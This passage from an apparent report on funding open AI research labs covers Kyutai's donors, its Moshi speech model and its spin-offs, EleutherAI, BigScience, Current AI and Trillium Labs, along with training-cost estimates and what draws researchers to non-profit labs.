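| Laurent Mazaré | Jane Street, a trading firm | Computer vision at DeepMind; machine learning software |
| Neil Zeghidour | Google DeepMind | Led a team working on generated audio |

Mazaré had left DeepMind for Jane Street in 2018, although press reports describe him as a DeepMind recruit. Most of the other recruits from industry labs came from Meta's Paris lab, which had opened in 2015 and trained many French researchers.

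Pérez gave the councillors several reasons why the researchers had moved. Competition between American companies had led their labs to publish less and share less code, which some researchers would not accept. They also disliked working in organisations with 3,000 researchers and a lot of internal politics. Some wanted their work to benefit Europe, and some liked the idea of starting something new. He called the free release of results non-negotiable. Kyutai's large endowment also gave the team far more compute than a new academic group could expect.

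This is a recruiter's account of his own team, like Altman's account of why people joined OpenAI. It is fairly plausible for Kyutai because the researchers gave up money to join. Filloux cites an estimate that senior scientists at Facebook earned well over $1 million a year on average, and Kyutai had no stock options to offer. Pérez admitted that this made hiring difficult. He said companies offered "monstrous" packages to people who had just finished their doctorates, and that Kyutai was recruiting slowly and not at any price.

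The lab stayed small, with eight permanent staff in September 2024. Défossez counted 22 people, from interns to postdoctoral researchers, in Journal du Net's *Kyutai créera plusieurs world models selon les cas d'usage* (2026), and Paquette reported about thirty researchers that September.

### Compute from a donor's company

Scaleway, Iliad's cloud subsidiary, has supplied Kyutai's compute from the start. Kyutai's *Model Card for Moshi* lists 127 Nvidia servers from Scaleway, with a total of 1,016 H100 chips. Ai2 later used almost exactly as many chips to train the larger Olmo 3 model. Renting 1,016 chips for a year at $2 to $4 per chip per hour would cost about $18 million to $36 million. Kyutai could afford this for several years, but it could not afford a cluster ten times larger for long.

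Niel said Scaleway would provide the chips at cost, according to The Decoder's *French AI lab Kyutai secures $330 million*. Pérez called Scaleway a crucial supplier rather than a partner. Some of Iliad's gift has therefore presumably returned to the Iliad group as payment for computing. If Scaleway did charge only cost, the group made no profit but gained a large, dependable customer for an expensive new cluster. Kyutai gained quick access to chips that were scarce in 2023. The arrangement seems reasonable for both sides, though a lab would find it awkward to leave a supplier whose owner is also its donor.

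### Moshi

Kyutai devoted its first months to Moshi, a model for spoken conversation that listens and talks at the same time. Most voice assistants used a chain of separate programs to detect speech, transcribe it, write an answer with a language model and read the answer aloud. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, point out that the delays add up to several seconds and that transcription loses tone of voice. These systems were also designed for people who take turns, although overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20 percent of spoken time.

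Moshi handles sound directly, in small units that a language model can predict much as it predicts words. An audio codec called Mimi produces these units by cutting sound into 80-millisecond frames, or 12.5 a second, and describing each frame with eight tokens. Each token is a choice from a codebook, a learned list of 2,048 (2¹¹) entries, so it carries 11 bits. One voice therefore needs 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits a second. Uncompressed 16-bit sound at the same sampling rate would need about 350 times as much.

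The first of the eight tokens mostly captures which speech sounds someone is making. Kyutai trained it to imitate WavLM, a Microsoft speech model that normally needs the audio that follows a sound to interpret it. Mimi learned to approximate WavLM's output from past audio alone, so it can run during a live conversation. The other seven tokens capture the voice and the acoustics, with each codebook describing the error left by the previous one. Audio quality suffered when the researchers put the speech-sound token at the start of this series, so they gave it a separate codebook alongside the others.

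At every 80-millisecond step, Moshi works with 17 tokens in three streams:

| Stream | Tokens per step | Source during a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi's words, as text | 1 | Generated by the model |
| Moshi's voice | 8 | Generated by the model |
| The user's voice | 8 | The microphone, through Mimi |

Moshi has no rule for deciding whose turn it is, because its voice and the user's each have a stream that runs all the time. When Moshi is quiet, it generates near-silence. If the user interrupts, their speech enters the user's stream at the next step and can change what Moshi generates.

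Moshi divides the work of predicting these tokens between two networks, because predicting them all in one long sequence would be too slow. Five minutes of a single voice comes to 30,000 tokens. A large network runs once per step, or 3,750 times in five minutes, and summarises the conversation so far. A much smaller one then produces the individual tokens for that step. The large network started out as Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters that Kyutai had trained on 2.1 trillion tokens of English, which gave Moshi some knowledge of the world.

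The text stream, which the researchers call the Inner Monologue, also uses that knowledge. Before producing each slice of sound, Moshi predicts a text token for what it is about to say. Roughly 65 percent of these tokens are padding, because people speak only three or four text tokens a second. The researchers found that predicting the text first greatly improved what Moshi said. The same design can also read text aloud if the text runs ahead of the sound, or transcribe speech if the sound runs ahead.

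Moshi's minimum delay is 160 milliseconds, or two 80-millisecond frames, the second of which is added because the acoustic tokens lag one frame behind the speech-sound token. In practice, the delay was about 200 milliseconds. Across ten languages, people take an average of 230 milliseconds to reply to each other, according to research cited by Défossez and colleagues.

Training data for this kind of conversation was scarce. Kyutai first used 7 million hours of ordinary audio, in which all the speakers share one track, and separated the speakers artificially. It then used 2,000 hours of phone calls, with each caller on a separate channel, to train Moshi to handle interruptions. Finally, it generated more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversations to turn the model into an assistant.

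Kyutai demonstrated Moshi in July 2024, calling it an "experimental prototype", according to Fortune (2024). In September it released the weights, the code for running the model and a long technical paper, under licences that allow commercial use. It did not release the training audio, so Moshi is an unusually well-documented open-weight model rather than a fully open one. Ai2 has a better claim to being fully open because it also publishes its training data, although Défossez told Journal du Net that, as far as he knew, Kyutai was the only leading research lab that was entirely open.

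Pérez told the councillors that eight people had built Moshi in six months, while OpenAI had spent two years with 80 people on a comparable system. His OpenAI figures came from the company's public information, and OpenAI was building a product for a much more capable model. Moshi talked quickly and tended to interrupt, knew much less than the best text models, and could not use tools. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Helium scored 54 percent, while Google's first Gemma model of similar size scored 64. Even so, a small team had solved a hard and neglected problem before much larger companies released anything similar.

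Other researchers have drawn on Moshi. *Context Spanning* (2026) cites PersonaPlex and Moshi-RAG. Nvidia researchers built PersonaPlex on Moshi, adding control over its voice and role, and Moshi-RAG lets the model look up facts while talking. *RetroThinker* (2026), a paper on getting speech models to think, also uses Moshi's architecture as background. Défossez said that Alibaba's Qwen speech model and Mistral's transcription model drew on Kyutai's work too.

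### After Moshi

In February 2025 Kyutai (2025) presented Hibiki, an open model for live speech translation. In January 2026 it released Invincible Voice, a prototype for people who have lost their speech to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The tool transcribes what someone says to the patient and suggests replies. The patient picks one by hand or by eye movement and hears it in a copy of their former voice, according to Univers Freebox's *Kyutai (Xavier Niel/Iliad) lance une toute nouvelle IA vocale*.

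The lab has also moved into vision and world models, which predict how a physical scene will change. In May 2026 Kyutai and ELLIS Institute Tübingen launched KE:SAI, a non-profit lab for this work in Paris and Tübingen, according to the institute's *A Premier Franco-German Partnership for Open Science in Physical AI* (2026). Kyutai provided the initial funding, Tübingen AI Center reports. The institute's scientific director, Schölkopf, is one of Kyutai's three advisers, so the grant was not fully independent, though it paid for open research and bought no shares.

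### Gradium

On 2 December 2025 Gradium announced that it had raised $70 million, about €60 million, to sell voice AI. Science|Business describes it as the first company to spin out of Kyutai. Zeghidour founded it with Défossez, Mazaré and Olivier Teboul, a former Google researcher, and became its chief executive. Three of the four founders had been among the six researchers on stage at Kyutai's launch.

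The investment firms FirstMark Capital and Eurazeo led the round, according to Bloomberg's *Eric Schmidt, Xavier Niel Back French AI Voice Startup Gradium* (2025). Niel, Saadé and Schmidt took part, and the investor list in Gradium's *Solving voice* (2025) also includes LeCun. All the funding was equity, according to Sifted's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt backs voice AI startup Gradium* (2025), so these investors own part of the company. Three donors, three founding researchers and one of the three original advisers therefore stand to profit if Gradium succeeds.

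Kyutai is not on the list of investors. It may have received founders' shares or some other payment, but the announcements mention none. Ai2, by contrast, had invested in its spin-out Xnor.ai and so could share in the price when Apple bought it.

The licences for Moshi and Mimi already let anyone build products with the models, so Gradium didn't need Kyutai's permission to use them. It gained the people who knew how the models worked, including many details that never get into a paper. Zeghidour said he wanted Gradium to be much better than any competitor on every objective measure of voice by the end of 2026, which gives the company good reason to keep its best methods to itself.

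In June 2026, six months after Gradium's launch, Défossez was speaking for Kyutai as its "chief exploration officer" and said the lab was still working on conversational speech. Someone with a role in both organisations may have to decide whether a new idea belongs in an open paper or in a product, and his shares give him a reason to prefer the product. Both organisations may well have rules about this, but the announcements don't describe any.

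### Kyutai Transfer

Paquette reported in L'Informé in September 2026 that Kyutai had quietly opened a commercial company, Kyutai Transfer, that summer. According to its statutes, the company sells consulting, expertise, training and technical help. The statutes also allow it to create innovative businesses or take stakes in them, in keeping with Kyutai's commitment to open science. Niel is a shareholder in L'Informé.

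Paquette calls Kyutai Transfer a subsidiary of the lab. In French company law that normally means the parent holds more than half the capital, so Kyutai probably controls it, but Paquette doesn't say whether anyone else owns a share. A spokesperson said partnerships would help sustain the research and that Kyutai would continue to publish all its work as open source, including work done for partners. Musset (2026) likewise reports in *Kyutai, le laboratoire d'IA de Xavier Niel, se lance dans le commercial* that the income should help sustain research. Neither article mentions a rule requiring all profit to go to the lab.

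Pérez had already told the councillors in 2024 that businesses might grow up around Kyutai, which could "bring value back to the founders" and give the lab income. He saw no urgency then and did not want researchers distracted by business. He had turned down or postponed most partnership requests because the team had no time for them.

### Who benefits?

Kyutai has a good reason to look for income. Its donors had planned only one round of gifts, and the period they had promised to cover was ending. But it probably wasn't desperate, since it had found enough money in May to help start another lab. The spokesperson compared Kyutai Transfer with the commercial arms of the Linux Foundation and the Institut Curie, a French cancer research foundation. Paquette objected that billionaires had not created either of those. But whether the donors can take money out matters more than how rich they are.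 If Kyutai owns all of Kyutai Transfer, the company can distribute profits only to the lab, which has no owners.

Kyutai also rejects the comparison with OpenAI, according to Musset. OpenAI moved its research and most of its staff into a company with outside investors, while Kyutai says its research will stay in the lab and remain open. The difference is real so far, but it could shrink if Kyutai Transfer sold shares to investors or invested in companies that the donors or staff also owned.

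Consulting is unlikely to replace the founding gifts. Customers can download Kyutai's models for free, so they will pay mainly for researchers' time, and the lab has only about thirty researchers. To earn even $18 million a year, the lower estimate for running Moshi's training cluster, each researcher would have to bring in about $600,000 in profit, which would leave little time for research. Stakes in successful companies could bring in far more, but Kyutai had apparently not taken one in Gradium, the most valuable company to come out of its work so far.

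The donors benefited privately from Kyutai before Gradium. Niel and Saadé were early investors in Mistral and Poolside, two AI companies that could use Kyutai's research and hire people it trained. CMA CGM told Bloomberg in 2023 that it planned to use AI in its operations, and Kyutai later helped the group and its newspaper, *La Provence*, turn articles into speech. Pérez acknowledged that the two French donors were contributing to an ecosystem in which they had other investments. He said they had direct but not privileged access to the lab's knowledge, since Kyutai shared its results with everyone.

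That answer is convincing for published models, which a rival shipping company could use just as freely, but less so for the researchers' time, which CMA CGM got and most other companies did not. It also does not address the chance to invest in Gradium. The donors knew the founders and their work better than almost anyone, because they had paid for two years of it. French companies can usually subtract a large part of such gifts from their tax bill, up to a limit, so taxpayers may have paid for some of the work too.

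None of this shows that the donors got a bargain, since outside firms led Gradium's funding round and had an incentive to negotiate a fair price. It would be odd for Kyutai to bar its researchers from starting companies, because it lists training future entrepreneurs among its public benefits. Researchers may also refuse to join a charity if they can never own shares in a company. The public still has Moshi, Mimi and the papers. But Kyutai apparently gave up the undivided attention of half its founding team without getting a share of Gradium, and it has to look for new money while its former donors own part of that company.

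## Labs without one wealthy founder: volunteers, grants and coalitions, 2020 to 2026

Kyutai could rent a large cluster immediately because its three donors had promised nearly €300 million. Other open AI projects began with no money, or with a few months of access to someone else's computer. EleutherAI, the best known of them, has a yearly budget about equal to what Ai2 spent in a week in 2024.

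### EleutherAI

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, where volunteers set out to build an open alternative to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-3 in May, but outsiders could use the model only through OpenAI's servers. Stella Biderman, now EleutherAI's executive director, was livid. She explains in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) that she did not want a model's developers to decide who could study it.

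The volunteers had skills and spare time but no large computers, so each new model depended on a company that would lend them some.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Who lent the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Google |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | Google |
| GPT-NeoX | February 2022 | 20 billion | CoreWeave, a cloud company |
| Pythia | 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | Stability AI, which made image generators |

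EleutherAI trained all of these on the Pile, a collection of text that its members had assembled from 22 sources and published. GPT-NeoX, the largest, was about a ninth the size of GPT-3, so the volunteers never matched the model that had prompted their work. Pythia has probably mattered more to researchers. It is a family of models trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 checkpoints saved from each, so anyone can check when a model learned something. In October 2026, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) still used Pythia as an example of a model released with its weights, data and code.

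In the early years anyone could join the server, read the discussions and propose a project. A project went ahead if enough members wanted to work on it and somebody found the compute. Large projects depended on compute from Google and CoreWeave, which gave those companies an effective veto over them.

The group became a non-profit in early 2023. A board now has final legal authority, though hundreds of volunteers still do research alongside the paid staff. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists Open Philanthropy, the Omidyar Network, Stability AI and Hugging Face (a company that hosts open models) as funders, but doesn't say how much each gave. It puts the yearly budget at under $3 million, which may leave out donated compute.

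Biderman says a prominent venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, more than 30 times its budget, if it gave up its 501(c)(3) status. She declined. Her account is the only evidence we have of the offer, and she did not name the investor. Foundations still ask her how they can know she won't "pull an OpenAI", so OpenAI's restructuring seems to have made fundraising harder even for a lab that had refused to give up its non-profit status.

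Because it has so little money, EleutherAI has stopped trying to build the largest open models, which Biderman leaves to organisations with far bigger budgets. It studies how models reach their answers, maintains datasets and training software whose users include government agencies, and has tested whether filtering dangerous text out of the training data makes an open model safer. This work is much cheaper than building the largest models, and companies have less reason to do it for everyone's benefit.

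### BigScience and the French supercomputer

BigScience also aimed to build an open model on the scale of GPT-3, but the French state provided its compute. This was roughly €3 million worth of time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Hugging Face coordinated the project as a year-long research workshop that began in May 2021, and more than a thousand researchers took part.

From March to July 2022, the BigScience collaboration used 384 of the Jean Zay supercomputer's Nvidia A100 chips to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM was nearly nine times as large as GPT-NeoX and slightly larger than GPT-3. It covered 46 human languages, including many that commercial developers had neglected.

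BigScience had a thousand people, too many to organise as loosely as EleutherAI had, so it divided the work among dozens of working groups on topics such as data, evaluation and law. It also drew up an ethical charter and wrote a licence for BLOOM that forbade certain harmful uses. Because of those restrictions, BLOOM would probably not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

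The supercomputer grant covered only one big training run, so BigScience could not revise the design and train again. Meta's first Llama models came out in February 2023 and soon overtook BLOOM, although the largest had only 65 billion parameters. Meta had trained that model on nearly four times as much text as BLOOM. A lab with continuing access to a cluster could have responded with a better-trained BLOOM, but BigScience had no permanent staff or budget, and its participants mostly went back to their employers and universities.

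### Current AI

Current AI, a non-profit that makes grants for public-interest AI, was supposed to provide more lasting funding. It launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists seven core partners, which are the French government, Google, Salesforce, three American foundations (Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern) and the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. Eight other countries joined, including Germany, Chile and Nigeria.

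Five more organisations, including Hugging Face and the Japanese company Sakana AI, appear only as "supporters". Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, took this to mean that they had committed less money. The launch release gives no amount for any partner. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, France contributed €100 million, which is about a quarter of the total.

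Nobody has published how much of the $400 million the partners have paid. Stanciuc reported in July 2026, seventeen months after the launch, that commitments had passed $400 million and that Current AI had just started spending. It still hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. If the reported figures are right, it had added little to its launch total in almost a third of that time.

Kahn calls the money an initial endowment. If Current AI treated it as an endowment and spent 5 percent a year, it would have $20 million a year for grants. If it spent everything over five years, it would have $80 million a year, but the partners would then have to decide whether to contribute again.

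It is also unclear who controls Current AI. Its founder, Martin Tisné, was chief executive of the AI Collaborative and France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit, so he had ties to two of the core partners. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, used to run AI strategy at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The launch release lists eleven business leaders as "champions", including Kyutai's Patrick Pérez and Reid Hoffman, an early donor to OpenAI, but it names no board members and does not describe whether or how the partners vote.

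Bdeir has stressed that the partners are "not investors, they're funders" and expect no return, which rules out one kind of conflict. But Google sells AI models, and Current AI wants to offer the public an alternative to company-owned models. Whether Google has a vote would matter a good deal if a grant threatened its business.

The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta started, was clearer about the leading role of companies when it set up its own 501(c)(3) research lab. It announced that an IBM director and a Meta representative would be founding co-chairs.

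Current AI had only recently begun to spend, so it had probably built little by July 2026. It plans to work on datasets, smaller models with specific uses, open-source tools and audits of AI systems. Tisné told Kahn that the bottleneck for public AI was data rather than compute. Governments hold useful records, such as health records, that are not on the internet, and they could assemble datasets that no company can. Tisné also thought small models would be easier to deploy safely and would use less energy.

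This is a sensible plan for a body backed by several governments, which can open up records that a lab could not buy. It is a less obvious route to the "public option" that Bdeir has compared to the World Wide Web. In Stanciuc's example, a farmer in rural India wants to ask about a diseased plant in her own language. She needs good data in that language, but also a capable model and somebody to pay for running it.

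In a smaller coalition in Canada, Mozilla and the Montreal research institute Mila are building free software that would let a hospital or small business run existing open models on its own machines. The project has an initial $5 million from Mozilla and $1 million from the hardware company Hypertec.

### Trillium Labs

Nathan Lambert and Tom Zick launched Trillium Labs in October 2026 to do open research on post-training, which Lambert had led at Ai2. Their first support came from Halcyon Futures and Schmidt Sciences. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, says on its page *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* that Halcyon backs people building organisations in AI safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Schmidt Sciences is part of the philanthropy of Wendy Schmidt and her husband Eric, one of Kyutai's three donors.

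Post-training used to be the affordable part of building a language model. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) writes that within 18 months it went from a fairly lightweight process to the main source of progress at the frontier. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute rose from 5 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in late 2026, while the share for pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, fell from 67 percent to 7 percent.

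The expense comes from the tasks that models now practise on in reinforcement learning. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) presents Microsoft's data on a million attempts from one day of a training run. A typical attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes, while a typical software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Lambert thinks attempts lasting over an hour probably use millions of tokens. Developers also often pay for a second model to grade work that no simple program can check.

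Open researchers also have less software and data to work with. Marin, a project that develops its models in public with money from the non-profit Open Athena, faced this problem in 2026. Feuer (2026) found in *Post-Training in the Open* that publicly available software for reinforcement learning was immature and that there was very little good public data for this kind of training. He notes that some start-ups buy closed datasets from brokers and hire large engineering teams to build private software.

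Marin instead built its own post-training software and data in the open, and used them on Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters that uses only about 2 billion for each token. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Like Olmo, it can still be useful for research because Marin has published what others need to repeat the work, though the lag would be a serious handicap for a company selling access to a model.

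Trillium seems to be aiming at the same kind of usefulness. Lambert describes it as "a non-profit working to build the open science of frontier AI" in Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*. He has not published a schedule of models in his recent talks, but he has listed six questions that he considers vastly underexplored:

- how to design a harness, the software that manages what a model sees and which tools it can use;
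- how training gives a model its character, and how this affects safety and trust;
- how to produce open practice tasks for reinforcement learning in large numbers;
- how to control the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers;
- how the results of reinforcement learning improve with more compute;
- how groups of models working together improve as they grow.

A small team could probably use models that others have released to study character or the length of a model's reasoning. The question about compute is much harder to answer on a small budget, because researchers have to make some large runs to see whether a pattern from small runs holds.

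Trillium therefore still needs much more money, or donated compute, to study post-training at full scale. Lambert says complete post-training at the frontier is becoming inaccessible, much as pretraining was at the start of 2023, and that fixing this "takes a lot of funding and commitment". The start-up Arcee used 1,152 of Nvidia's H100 chips to post-train the model discussed below. At $2 an hour per chip, a month on that cluster would cost about $1.7 million, more than half of EleutherAI's yearly budget.

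### What the money can buy

Arcee's model is a good comparison for these budgets because the company was also short of money. In late 2025 it risked much of its remaining cash on one model, Trinity Large, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* puts the project's cost at about $20 million, roughly half the venture capital Arcee had raised. Arcee trained the base model on 17 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days.

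That comes to 1.6 million chip-hours, or about $8 million at an assumed price of $5 an hour. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* reports that the $20 million covered compute, salaries, data and operations for four models over six months. This is more plausible than the $20 million paying only for those chip-hours, because each would then have cost more than $12.

The reasoning version of Arcee's model, which has about 400 billion parameters, scored 91.9 on PinchBench, a test of AI agents, close to the 93.3 scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was much weaker on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, scoring 76.3 against 89.2. The team had to cut post-training short because it ran out of time on the cluster. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking* says that tight funds forced the company to choose its priorities carefully. That is probably true, but one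 would also expect a company to say so after a project had succeeded.

Nobody outside the companies knows what a frontier training run costs in late 2026, but earlier figures allow a rough estimate. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts the cost of Google's Gemini, first released in December 2023, at $191 million. The research group Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had been growing about 2.4 times a year. Three more years at that rate would bring the cost to 191 × 2.4³, or about $2.6 billion. If costs only doubled each year, it would be about $1.5 billion.

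The table compares these costs with the yearly budgets. Kyutai's yearly budget is its €300 million spread over an assumed four years, or €75 million a year, converted at the exchange rate implied by Gradium's funding round. Ai2's $152 million award runs for five years.

| Source of money | Per year | Projects like Arcee's it could fund each year | Years needed to fund one frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
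| EleutherAI's budget | Under $3 million | Less than 0.15 | More than 860 |
| NSF's part of Ai2's award | $15 million | 0.75 | About 170 |
| Ai2's whole award | $30 million | 1.5 | About 86 |
| Current AI's commitments, over five years | $80 million | 4 | About 33 |
| Kyutai's pledge | $87 million | 4.4 | About 30 |

EleutherAI could not pay for a project like Arcee's even over seven years, though it can employ a small staff and run many experiments on existing models. Ai2's award could in principle pay for a large open model every year, but much of Nvidia's half is probably equipment, which leaves less money to spend. Unlike Arcee, Ai2 also needs to document and publish its data.

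Kyutai's yearly sum would cover a project like Arcee's and leave most of the money for speech and vision research. But no lab in the table can afford a frontier run. Kyutai's entire pledge, about $350 million, would pay for less than a seventh of one. Even if Current AI raised its full $2.5 billion and spent nothing on datasets or audits, it could pay for roughly one run, and competitors would probably overtake the resulting model within months. The $2.6 billion figure for a frontier run starts from a 2023 model, so it may well leave out much of the post-training, in which case a run would cost even more.

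To get around this, the computer scientist Ben Recht proposes in argmin's *Public Intelligence* that a large industrial consortium supply compute for models with open weights, code and training data. He says the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot arguably trained strong models for under $10 million each, while venture firms give ten times that to start-ups with few concrete ideas. Each member's share of the cost would be tiny. Like Tisné, he considers data the harder problem.

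Arcee's experience partly supports Recht, since $20 million is very little for a group of large technology companies. But, as with Olmo 3, the final training run is only part of the cost, so "under $10 million" is too low for planning a lab. The consortium would also have to keep paying, since an open model from early 2026 is already old, but most of its prospective members have models of their own to train.

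### Comparing the sources of money

A lab can combine several kinds of funding, as Ai2 does, but each has a different effect on what the lab can do. The table compares them using cases from this report.

| | Single donor or small group | Coalition | Project grant | Commercial income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Ai2 spent $145 million in 2024 | $400 million committed to Current AI | $30 million a year for Ai2's open-model project | Kyutai's commercial arm has published no figures |
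| Speed | Kyutai demonstrated Moshi eight months after its launch | Current AI had just begun spending after 17 months | Ai2's cluster opened nine months after the award | Slow, because the lab needs customers first |
| Independence | High until the donor reconsiders | No single funder need dominate, but the lab must satisfy several | Freedom within an approved plan | Customers influence what researchers work on |
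| If a funder leaves | The lab may lose most of its budget | It loses one share, about a quarter in France's case | The project shrinks or ends | It loses one customer's fees |

Comparing Current AI's speed with Kyutai's is a little unfair, because a grant-maker has to choose projects before work can start, while Kyutai's donors presented a team of researchers on the day they announced the money. Even so, a coalition of governments, companies and foundations was always likely to be slower than three businessmen, so a lab that needs compute this year can't rely on it.

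Coalitions' funding is also less diverse than their lists of partners suggest. Omidyar's money supports both EleutherAI and Current AI, and Schmidt's supports Kyutai and Trillium. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the Omidyar Network has also bought a stake in Anthropic, saying it wants to maintain the company's ethical commitments, and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion. If two or three such donors lost interest in open AI, several labs could lose money at once.

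Commercial income would reduce that risk, but there may not be enough of it. Lambert notes that many companies are moving into the same business, adapting and running open models for customers, and that it isn't clear who will pay to build the next generation. Much of the money behind American open-weight models so far has come from investors rather than customers. Mint reports that Reflection AI raised more than $2 billion before releasing its first open model, and that Nvidia has become one of the largest backers of such companies. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs a model, so it can profit from open models without charging for them. A charity has no shares to sell to Nvidia, but it can accept Nvidia's chips, as Ai2 did.

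Mike Kubzansky, who runs the Omidyar Network, argues that philanthropy should not try to match companies' capital spending but can still matter by filling gaps they leave. EleutherAI's record supports his argument. It also survived when Stability AI, one of its funders, ran into financial difficulties and lost its chief executive in 2024. EleutherAI had other backers and a budget small enough for them to sustain. Ai2 had much more to lose when its main donor began to reconsider its support.

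## Why researchers join non-profit labs and why they leave

Non-profit labs also have to compete with companies for researchers. OpenAI's first researchers joined a charity while Google was preparing counteroffers, and Kyutai's took jobs without stock options. Other researchers later left OpenAI for Google, and the core of Ai2's Olmo team went to Microsoft. Higher pay can't explain why researchers joined these labs, though it is the obvious explanation for the departures.

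### What a charity may pay

US law does not limit charity salaries, but it requires them to be reasonable and taxes any "excess benefit", the part of an insider's pay that exceeds the value of the work. Suppose a charity pays its chief executive $3 million for work worth $2 million. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2001), the executive owes 25 percent of the excess, or $250,000, and may owe another 200 percent, or $2 million, unless the executive undoes the deal before the IRS assesses the 25 percent tax. Managers who knowingly approved the pay can owe 10 percent of the excess, up to a cap that Congress has since raised.

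The IRS's *Rebuttable presumption* sets out how boards can protect themselves when they set pay. Directors with no personal interest in the decision must approve the pay in advance, rely on suitable data about comparable pay, and record their reasons at the time. The IRS then presumes the pay is reasonable unless it finds enough evidence against the data on comparable pay.

When setting pay, a non-profit lab's board may consider what companies pay for similar jobs. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) allows comparisons with "similarly situated organizations, both taxable and tax-exempt", and with written offers from similar institutions competing for the same person. In its examples, a university's board does not have suitable data if it relies only on a national survey that groups all university presidents together, but it does if the survey sorts universities by size and region. A lab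 with 200 staff might therefore have trouble justifying a salary by citing average pay at Google, but it would have a good case if Google had made a written offer to the person the lab wanted to keep.

The excess-benefit tax matters less for researchers than for executives, because it applies only to people with substantial influence over the charity and to their relatives. The IRS exception for initial contracts also generally covers fixed pay that a newcomer agrees to before having such influence. Ai2 filed its 2023 and 2024 returns as a private foundation. Private foundations come under separate rules on self-dealing, which also allow reasonable pay.

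The law would allow a charity to pay a researcher millions of dollars in cash, as OpenAI nearly did in 2016. But a charity has no shares to grant, and a bonus is a poor substitute because, unlike the value of shares in a start-up, it may have to be capped. If a board wants legal protection for an insider's discretionary bonus when it signs the contract, it has to cap total pay at an amount that would be reasonable as a fixed salary.

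### What scientists will give up to publish

A lab that can't match companies' pay may still attract people who want to publish. To measure how much pay scientists would give up to publish, the economist Scott Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing a job search and compared the offers each had received (*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, 1999).

Comparing different people's salaries would have been misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern therefore compared offers to the same person, using a model that amounts to:

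log(salary) = the scientist's own pay level + *b* × (1 if the job allows publishing, otherwise 0) + error

When Stern left out the scientist's own pay level, *b* was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. When he included it, *b* was −0.27, meaning that jobs that allowed publishing paid about 24 percent less (e^−0.27 ≈ 0.76). Stern gives the figure as roughly 25 percent.

The estimate rests on very little data. Only 66 biologists had more than one research offer, with 166 offers between them, and the salary analysis used 123 of those offers. More than 90 percent of the jobs allowed publishing, so the comparison depends on about a dozen that didn't. The effect was smaller and only marginally significant when Stern excluded academic jobs. The average salary was just over $60,000, so we can't be sure that the same percentage applies to someone choosing between offers worth millions.

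Later surveys found that people vary widely around this average. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering about jobs with and without the right to publish. Some would hardly give up publishing for any salary, but over a third of those most likely to look for research jobs in industry would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who thought highly of their own ability, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing, and they also expected higher pay in jobs that allowed it.

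A non-profit lab needs to persuade only a few dozen researchers who care a lot about publishing, and they may be unusually good. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that students who preferred industry cared more about salary and resources than those who preferred academia. But the best candidates still expect high pay as well as the freedom to publish.

Some researchers publish mainly to advance their careers. *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach's survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, warns that people who accept lower pay so they can publish for this reason may later demand more money or leave. A lab that publishes everything could have this problem more than most, because rivals can read what its staff have done.

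### What the data on moves can show

Publishing AI papers seems to lead to jobs at big companies. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. It compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar referee scores and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM by 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers.

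The same economists followed 150,000 computer scientists. Among people who finished doctorates in 2005, 5 percent worked for one of the six companies three years later and 26 percent had tenure-track university posts. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were 11 and 15 percent. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) quotes a figure of 70 percent for new AI PhDs who go straight into industry, compared with the 53 percent that Miserocchi and her colleagues found for all computer science doctorates from 2020. The difference may be because AI specialists are more likely to choose companies.

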